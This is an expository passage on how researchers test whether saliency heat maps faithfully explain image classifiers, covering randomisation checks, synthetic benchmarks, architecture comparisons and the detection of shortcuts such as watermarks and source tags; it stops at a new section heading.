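Deletion tests alter the image, so a fall in the score may come from the damage instead of the lost evidence. Other tests avoid this problem by creating cases where researchers already know part of the right answer. If researchers destroy everything a network has learned, a map that explains the learning has to change. If they build an image or a network so that one region cannot affect the score, a correct map gives that region no credit.

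### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests. The first replaces trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the first, and computes a new heat map for the same image after each step. The second trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. That network can memorise the wrong labels (it reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images), but it does no better than chance on new images. If its heat map for a new image looks like the original network's, the map contains little information about how images relate to labels.

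Adebayo and colleagues scrambled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They also ran both tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They used four measures to compare maps:

- the rank correlation of the pixel values, with their signs
- the same correlation for absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of values in small patches
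- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

The two-pixel network shows why signs matter here. Suppose scrambling changes its output weights from 1 and 2 to −1 and −2. The score goes from 5 to −5, and gradient times input goes from (5, 0) to (−5, 0). The rank correlation between the two signed maps is −1 because the order of the pixels has reversed, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1 because those values have not changed.

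Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, both failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The correlation between their signed values and those of the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization.

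Shuffling the labels led to similar results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive values to most of the digit, so it would look reasonable to someone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

Whether a method passes can depend on the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing, but its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

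They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no classifier. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. A network with one random 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions, helps explain the resemblance. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In an even area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even though the network has learned nothing.

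### The image inside the map

Gradient times input multiplies gradients by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies them by the input's difference from a baseline. Neither multiplier depends on the model's weights, so some of the visible structure in these heat maps comes from the image itself.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by running integrated gradients on Inception with and without the multiplier. Without it, the maps looked random from the third scrambling step onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. For a text classifier, the maps changed quickly even with the multiplier. Such a network receives each word as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the attributions over the list, so the multiplier's effects largely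 cancel.

They advise comparing the maps with and without the multiplier, which seems a sensible way to see how much of the heat map comes from the input image. But the version without the multiplier isn't necessarily the better explanation, because the multiplier makes the values add up to the change in score. The signed values of the version with the multiplier did respond to the scrambling, and drawing the map with absolute values hides that response.

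### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can stay the same between a trained and a random network for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may well respond to it, and a trained network should too. The two maps will then be similar even if the method describes both networks correctly. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object near the centre.

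They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on other parts of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to classify the digit and a second learned to classify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. A third task divided ImageNet classes into two groups and paired a small picture from each, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the picture from the first group.

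Guided backpropagation passed on all of these tasks, and the plain gradient passed on those for which Yona and Greenfeld showed its maps. For example, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both pictures. The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, and the network for the paired pictures was right only about 77% of the time. Still, these examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned.

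These results do not show that guided backpropagation explains the choice between classes. Nie and colleagues had found that the method selects parts of the image mainly in the convolutional layers. Training a network to ignore baboons can change those layers, which would also change the map. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, guided backpropagation can still return nearly the same map for two different classes.

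A second objection concerns the measurement and the order of scrambling. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between two tests. One test replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the scrambling test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three of those methods.

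They traced part of this conflict to SSIM. For two patches A and B, one factor of the index is

(2 × covariance of A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c),

where c is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and c is 0.01. Two identical patches have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 2.01/2.01 = 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0, so it is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score on a test that rewards change. Since gradients in deep networks resemble noise, part of their good result may come from the grain in their maps.

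Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the score depend on it, and a correct map leaves the grass blank before and after scrambling. Strong activations tend to remain important. Suppose every activation in one group is ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total has about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

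Networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, change even less. Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. A correct heat map should also stay similar, because the network still computes much the same thing.

Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, and the deletion test they use as a comparison has weaknesses too, since it can reward any map that covers the object. But their point about noise doesn't depend on that comparison. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because an unchanged map is a serious warning when the network's scores have changed completely, but a map that changes more is not necessarily more accurate.

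### Grids of photographs

Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it marks the right place. For that, researchers can compose an image from parts and check where the credit goes. The grid pointing game joins several photographs of different classes into one image, often two by two, and asks for the map of one class. The score is

(positive attribution inside the photograph of that class) / (positive attribution in the whole grid).

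A map that spreads its values evenly over four photographs scores 0.25, and one that has all its values inside the right photograph scores 1. Including the whole photograph helps because the network may use the object's surroundings.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that the right answer is still uncertain. In one of their grids, two photographs showed different breeds of dog, and features of the second dog raised the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct.

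Their DiFull test removes this uncertainty by changing the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other photographs therefore cannot affect its score. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to see whether a method highlights that class wherever it appears. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the final classifiers, so features near the border between two photographs can still mix.

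Rao and colleagues produced 2,000 maps per method for each test, mainly with VGG19 and ResNet152. In DiFull, Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. HiResCAM corrects this flaw. Gradient methods did almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is automatically zero. The test can expose a definite error, but passing it doesn't show that a method divides credit correctly within the photograph that affects the score.

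In the ordinary grid test, integrated gradients and gradient times input did poorly at the pixel level, where positive values were nearly as common outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it starts from the last convolutional layer and so explains only the end of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied the two gradient methods at that layer, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from an easier task.

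Blurring also reduced the gap. On VGG19, integrated gradients for the pixels located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM after heavy blurring, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a 448-pixel grid. The blur cancels positive and negative values that alternate from pixel to pixel, leaving a map of which areas raised the score overall. Blurring did not help gradient times input in networks with batch normalisation, a step that centres activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that the centring scrambles the signs of the contributions, and adding batch normalisation to VGG19 did remove the improvement.

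LRP located the right photograph well at every layer, but only with suitable settings. In the convolutional layers, the best-performing version passes relevance only through positive terms. The score counts only positive attribution, so the test may favour this kind of rule.

### Computer-made scenes and birds

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions about images to determine which objects a heat map should highlight. Its 10,000 computer-generated scenes each contain three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a good map should highlight the only tiny cyan sphere in the scene. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, which involve counting or comparing objects and can have several relevant objects.

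The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The main score, mass accuracy, is the share of a map's total value that falls on the relevant object. These are the averages for all correctly answered simple questions:

| Method | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 |

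Grad-CAM and deconvolution did worst. Integrated gradients and LRP placed more than 90% of their total credit on objects, and most of the credit they placed outside the target fell on other objects rather than the background.

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its score on this same benchmark. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended. The size of the target object also affected scores. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82, close to LRP's 0.91.

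The test also assumes that the network uses the object named in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which nobody can answer without seeing the object. The best methods' scores rose by at most 0.02, so the assumption seems reasonable. But Sixt and Landgraf later showed with LRP that a map can highlight the right object for each question and still be the same for a right and a wrong answer.

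*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes it possible to remove parts of the image cleanly and observe the network's response, instead of deciding in advance which part matters. Its dataset has 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The 50,000 training images include birds with parts missing, labelled with every species that the remaining parts would fit. Because the network has been trained on such birds, a drop in the score when the beak is removed reflects the lost beak rather than an unfamiliar gap in the image.

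Several tests use this design. One removes each of the five parts in turn and computes the rank correlation between the drops in the class score and the attributions on the parts. Another checks whether the parts that a map marks as important are enough to keep the prediction. A third compares the maps for two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. If the first species shares the beak and tail and the second shares the wings and feet, the map for the first should give more credit to the beak and tail than the map for the second does.

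Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The methods were fairly good at finding the important parts but poor at ranking them. The order of the methods also changed between networks, and RISE and gradient times input, for example, swapped places. Integrated gradients had the best average among the methods that work with any of the networks. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, possibly because their maps are too coarse for such small parts.

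Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the poor ranking could mean either that the maps are wrong or that one number per part is too simple a description of the network. Like occlusion, the test also handles redundant evidence poorly, so a map that correctly marks both the beak and the tail as important could get a low score.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Researchers can control artificial scenes, but the results may not carry over to photographs or newer networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of 13 attribution methods on eight networks. They used the same 1,000 photographs for every network, taken from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which people have marked the object's exact outline. Each heat map was for the class that the network predicted.

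The eight networks included a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The others were Swin-B, which uses attention inside windows; PVT-v2, which uses attention to a reduced set of positions; MaxViT-S, which combines local and image-wide attention; MobileViT, which mixes convolution and attention; and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. Attention rollout and AttnLRP could run only on ViT-B/16, but the other 11 methods ran on all eight networks.

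Two measures of location gave quite different results. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside a rectangle drawn around the object, and the final score is the share of images with a hit. The energy version measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline. Suppose that only x1 in the two-pixel network belonged to the object. The maps (4, 1) and (3, 2) would both score a hit, but their energy scores would be 0.8 and 0.6.

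The rectangles covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scored 0.61 in the pointing game. The exact outlines covered 18%, so the random level for the energy version is 0.18. Nishankar and colleagues computed the energy version for six gradient and CAM methods, two of which are shown in the table.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, pointing | VarGrad, energy |
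|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random level | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

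Grad-CAM had a pointing score of 1.00 on Swin-B, but its maps put only 0.51 of their energy on the object. A high pointing score is easy to get because the objects are mostly large and central, so a single peak near the middle usually lands in the rectangle. None of the six methods put more than 0.60 of the energy on the object for any network, and VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on this measure for five of the eight networks.

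Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT was below the random level. Like Swin-B, this network has a 7-by-7 grid of features, but each position draws on the whole image. In a sample of only 20 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of the features varied much less across the grid than in Swin-B, which may explain why the peak of the map landed in the wrong place. By energy, Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on this network, somewhat better than random, so its maps had some relation to the object.

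Grad-CAM++ was even less dependable. Its pointing score was 0.97 on ResNet-50 but 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a sum that can be close to zero when every token affects the class score through the same softmax, which greatly magnifies small numerical errors. In a separate check on MaxViT-S, it failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images.

For the pointing game, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods had the same order on every network, while unrelated rankings would give about zero. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, the correlation was only 0.17. Results on a convolutional network are therefore a weak guide to which method will locate objects best on a newer one. FunnyBirds had suggested a weaker version of this conclusion.

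The comparison also measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was much more stable than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.09 against 1.94 (lower is better). But rollout's maps were nearly flat, and it scored only 0.64 in the pointing game. Stability is useful only if the map is also informative, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable. VarGrad averaged 73.5 on Swin-B, mostly because of a few images with extreme values. The software can also affect these figures. Grad-CAM's score fell from 1.94 to 0.27 with another implementation that read a different layer.

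Nishankar and colleagues used only one random seed for the methods that involve random sampling. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in size may account for some of what looks like an effect of architecture. With eight networks, the statistical tests could confirm only large differences between methods. For instance, SmoothGrad was reliably better than the plain gradient in the pointing game, but most smaller gaps in the rankings could be chance.

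The study took absolute values before computing the energy scores, so evidence against the class counted as much as evidence for it. This puts signed methods at a disadvantage if they correctly mark background that lowers the class score. Grad-CAM's separate problem is its coarse grid, which spreads some of its energy past the edge of an object even if it picks the right cells.

### When the right map lies outside the object

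A perfect energy score would not prove that a map is faithful, because the outline shows where a person sees the object, not what the network used. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also mention classifiers that detect a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep in it, and a faithful map of that decision has to highlight the hills.

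Suppose a network gets 80% of its score for "cow" from the grass and 20% from the animal. A correct map would have an energy score of 0.2. A method that traced the animal would score 1.0, even though its map would hide the network's reliance on grass. A network may also use only part of an object, such as a bird's beak, so a map that highlights the whole object may be wrong too.

Grad-CAM's 0.51 on Swin-B is therefore hard to interpret. The other 0.49 may be an error in the map, or it may show surroundings that the network used. Comparing methods on the same network helps a little. On the larger EfficientViT, 0.57 of VarGrad's energy fell on the object, compared with only 0.27 of Grad-CAM's. One would expect a lower figure for VarGrad if the network relied mainly on the background, so Grad-CAM is probably at fault. This is not conclusive, because VarGrad shows where the slopes are unstable,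 not where the score came from.

The composed tests treat the background differently. The grid counts an object's surroundings as part of the right answer, and CLEVR-XAI makes them uninformative. FunnyBirds removes background objects to see whether the score falls. Researchers can also place the decisive cue outside the object, for example by adding a watermark to one class's training images, and then check whether the map highlights it.

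## Whether heat maps reveal shortcuts

A watermark that appears mainly on one class of training images can become a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes an irrelevant correlation in the data from a shortcut, which exists only if the model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some of these correlations also hold outside the dataset, since waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the pictures, for example if one photographer took and signed all the waterbird pictures. Accuracy on test images from the same collection does not reveal such a shortcut, so many researchers hope heat maps will.

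### The horse tag

The best-known success comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' reactions.) They used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes.

The first was a Fisher vector classifier, a type that predates deep networks. It describes the edges in many small patches, summarises these descriptions for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and passes the result to a linear support vector machine. The second was a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on PASCAL VOC photographs. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%.

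For a horse picture, the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse images had such a tag, and all the tagged images came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output and heat map hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the credit that Landecker and colleagues saw on the backgrounds of chairs and dalmatians, which nobody tested by editing the pictures. But this famous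 shortcut was found in the older type of classifier, not in the deep network.

### Clustering heat maps with SpRAy

Someone who looks at only a few heat maps may miss a shortcut that affects one image in five. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, therefore sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for every image in the class.
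2. Shrink all the maps to the same size, such as 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. For n maps, the recommended number of neighbours is about log(n).
4. Use the links to find out how many groups there are, and look at examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. W contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and D has each map's total link strength on its diagonal. L has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups with no links between them. For example, if four maps form two separate pairs with links of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of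 L and looked for the same kind of jump.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses. One group came from pictures in which the classifier used the horse and rider, and another from pictures in which it used hurdles and similar scenery. The other two came from tagged pictures, one from those in portrait format and one from those in landscape. The same analysis of the photographs, or of the deep network's heat maps, indicated only one group.

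SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needs square images, so the program had padded the borders by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes earlier, so finding it is better evidence for SpRAy than finding the horse tag, which they already knew about.

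*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three free programs that together cover the whole procedure. Zennit computes the heat maps and lets the user choose a different LRP rule for each type of layer. CoRelAy does the clustering, and ViRelAy displays the clusters in a web browser with the images and heat maps.

One weakness of SpRAy is that it compares maps position by position. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark that appears in different places across images would probably end up in several groups, one for each position. The two groups of horse tags are a mild example of this.

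Rare cases are another problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for correcting shortcuts when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always accompanies one class. Many of these methods need to know which training images contain the shortcut, and SpRAy can supply these labels. It separated the groups clearly in a simple case where half the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white, but it struggled with more complex features and very unequal groups. The number of neighbours may be part of the reason. With 1,000 maps, log(n) is about 7, but a map in a group of five has only four others in its group, so some of its neighbours must come from other groups.

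### A watermark that carried no information

The horse tag was informative, and it was also a conspicuous piece of text. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked which of these properties makes a heat map highlight a mark. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a pale, translucent logo with text to some of them, always in the same place near the top. They trained networks in three settings:

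- Informative: the mark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Uninformative: the mark was on 50% of each.
- Absent: no training image had the mark.

The networks in the first setting learned the shortcut. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more likely to be a dog than a random cat picture. These networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same 80/20 pattern, but only 0.79 when half of each class had the mark. Networks from the uninformative setting scored 0.89 on both test sets.

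The researchers then made two copies of every test image, one with the mark and one without, and computed heat maps with five methods. Gradient SHAP, the only one of these not described so far, is a version of integrated gradients based on random sampling. For each map they calculated

relative importance = (average absolute value inside the marked area) / (average absolute value over the whole image).

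A relative importance of 1 means that the area is no more important than the rest of the image. On images without the mark, the average was between 1.0 and 1.2. It was higher on images with the mark in every setting, including the one where the network was trained without it. The first three columns of figures give the average relative importance on marked images. The last two show how much of the variation in relative importance depended on whether the test image had the mark, and on whether the mark had been informative or uninformative in training.

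| Method | Informative | Uninformative | Absent | Explained by presence | Explained by informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

An edge detector, which has no access to any network, scored 1.7 on the marked images. A mark that lights up in one of these heat maps is therefore very weak evidence that the network used it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning brightness and sharp contrast in the test image.

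To separate brightness from contrast, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well as before. But for Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, the mark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal in the first two settings and no clear change in the third. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the marked area more importance.

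A linear example shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose a pale pixel has the value 0.9 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 1.8. After the inversion its value is 0.1, and an equivalent network has a weight of −2 and a bias of 2. The output is still 1.8, but the pixel now contributes −0.2 and the bias contributes 2. The absolute value of the pixel's contribution has fallen from 1.8 to 0.2. This is the baseline problem again, because a baseline of zero means black in one version and white in the other.

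A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs. The networks had to distinguish animals from vehicles, using separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative setting, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures were brighter. In the uninformative setting, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter brighter. In all settings, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones. The fifth, deconvolution, gave the channel extra importance in both darker and brighter images, but only when lightness had been informative in training, as a method for finding shortcuts should.

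### How far the result reaches

The percentages in the last column are small partly because the calculation pools images with and without the mark. The mark's presence makes such a large difference that other factors can account for only a small share. On marked images alone, the αβ rule gave the area 2.0 times the average importance when the mark was informative and 1.7 times when it wasn't. All five methods showed a statistically significant difference in this direction. The maps therefore contain some information about what the networks learned, but a user with only one network cannot tell whether a value such as 1.9 is high or low.

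Taking absolute values may hide more of this information. Suppose two pixels in the marked area have the values 3 and 3 in one network, and 3 and −3 in another. The absolute average is 3 for both, but the signed average is 3 for the first and 0 for the second, where the mark as a whole favours neither class.

The mark affected even the networks trained without it, whose performance fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.87 when half of each class had the mark. A faithful map should show that effect, even though it isn't a shortcut. Similarly, a network trained with uninformative marks may use the mark to correct the pixels beneath it. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether heat maps identify shortcuts than of whether they are faithful.

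Clark and colleagues used only one kind of network for each experiment, a small one with three convolutional layers, and ran the methods with their default settings. They defend the defaults by arguing that someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no right answer to tune the settings against. That is a fair reason not to tune, but LRP's developers recommend using different rules for different layers, which doesn't require tuning on known answers, and the experiments did not include that combination.

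A conspicuous mark doesn't always light up in a heat map. In the horse study, the deep network's LRP maps, made with an αβ rule, did not highlight the tag, and the tag did not change the network's output. This case is not directly comparable to the cats and dogs, because the logo there was larger than the tag, covering about 12% of the image.

### Varying the share of marked images

Hinns and Martens had obtained a more encouraging result a few months earlier. They trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. The share of zebras with a watermark varied between training sets. They then explained each network's decisions on the same test images, all of which had a watermark.

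Segment attribution tables avoid SpRAy's problem with position. A separate program finds named parts of each image, such as the eyes, mane and watermark. The method averages the heat map over each part and ranks the parts by the absolute value of that average. Averaging these ranks over many images shows which parts usually matter most, wherever they appear.

The watermark stood out clearly once 15% of the zebra training images had one. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3 out of 12 parts, but accuracy on marked and unmarked test images still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. At the highest shares, its rank reached about 1.5 and the accuracy gap grew to 50 points. The network then classified every marked image as a zebra and every unmarked one as a horse.

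The test images stayed the same, so the change in rank must come from a difference between the networks and cannot be explained by brightness or contrast. This seems to conflict with the cat and dog experiment, in which networks trained without the mark gave it the most importance. The order of operations may explain part of the conflict, since Hinns and Martens averaged the signed values before taking the absolute value. Repeating the cat and dog experiment with signed averages would test this.

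The zebra experiment has no setting where horses and zebras have watermarks equally often. Its results therefore show that the maps respond to training, but not that they distinguish a shortcut from a harmless mark that is common in the training images. The researchers themselves also put "watermark" on the list of parts, so they already knew what to look for.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

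A hospital that buys a classifier may not know to look for a tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained some networks to associate one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and also trained normal networks that used none of these.

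They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. When the test image contained the tag, the shortcut networks' maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. The normal networks' maps also resembled this ideal map, at 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks did not use the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the shortcut network's (0.71). These false alarms are consistent with what Clark and colleagues later found.

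A user who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without it. For such images, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for shortcut and normal networks, with a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays. The other three methods' maps differed more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But grainy maps from any two separately trained networks may differ, and the user wouldn't know from a difference on these images to look for a tag.

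The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the four methods, even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no outline and can cover most of the picture. Landecker suspected the same cue in the AnimalDB photographs.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for networks with a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that did, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images.

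Heat maps may contain information about shortcuts that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained a second classifier to predict from a heat map whether it came from a network with a shortcut. They used 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each kind for testing. On simple drawings of shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for added noise, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class without the shortcut, it was right at least 84% of the time.

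These results qualify the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, because the maps evidently change in systematic ways. But the second classifier learned from dozens of networks that all had the same shortcut, and someone who has only one network and doesn't suspect a shortcut would have no such examples to train a classifier on.

### Checking a suspicion by changing the image

A heat map can show a bright spot on a tag for several reasons. The network may treat the tag as evidence for the class, it may use the tag to correct nearby pixels, or the attribution method may favour bright pixels and sharp edges. Editing the image should give different results in each case. If the tag is a shortcut to "horse", adding it to other pictures should make the network classify them as horses, regardless of where the heat map is bright.

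Adebayo and colleagues used this test to score networks. They took images that lacked the tag and that the network did not assign to the tag's class, added the tag, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. If 180 out of 200 images switch to that class, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as having a shortcut only if its score was above 0.85, and as normal only if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. So even this study of heat maps relied on edited images to establish which networks had a shortcut.

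Adding any new object to a picture may change the network's output, so an edit also needs a comparison. Adding a different mark of the same size and brightness would show whether the effect is specific to the tag. Because real training images contain the tag, an image with an added tag is more like the training data than one with a grey patch.

Recording the class score is better than recording only the predicted class. A small shift in the score can reveal a reliance too weak to change the predicted class, such as the zebra networks' reliance on the watermark at a 25% share.

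Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the correction method that worked most consistently for Delzer and Bender, also depends on edited images. A generator makes small changes to a picture until the classifier's output changes, and the method adds such pictures to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the class. In their comparison, correction methods based on explanations generally did better than those that did not use explanations. However, so few images lacked the usual shortcut that choosing between versions of a corrected network was unreliable.

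Some shortcuts aren't confined to a region that researchers can cut out of the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. In such cases researchers can instead change the test set so that every scanner type appears equally often with and without a fracture. In the cat and dog experiment, this kind of test, which broke the link between the mark and the class, clearly separated the shortcut networks from the uninformative-mark networks, although their heat maps had looked much the same.

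## What a heat map cannot establish about a model's reasoning

Editing a picture shows directly how the network responds to the edit, but a heat map may not. Many people take a positive value to mean that raising the pixel would raise the class score, and a value of zero to mean that changing the pixel would make no difference. In the two-pixel network, however, integrated gradients with a white baseline gave x1 a value of −5, although brightening x1 raises the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences are unreliable for a whole class of methods.

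### Guessing how the score changes near the image

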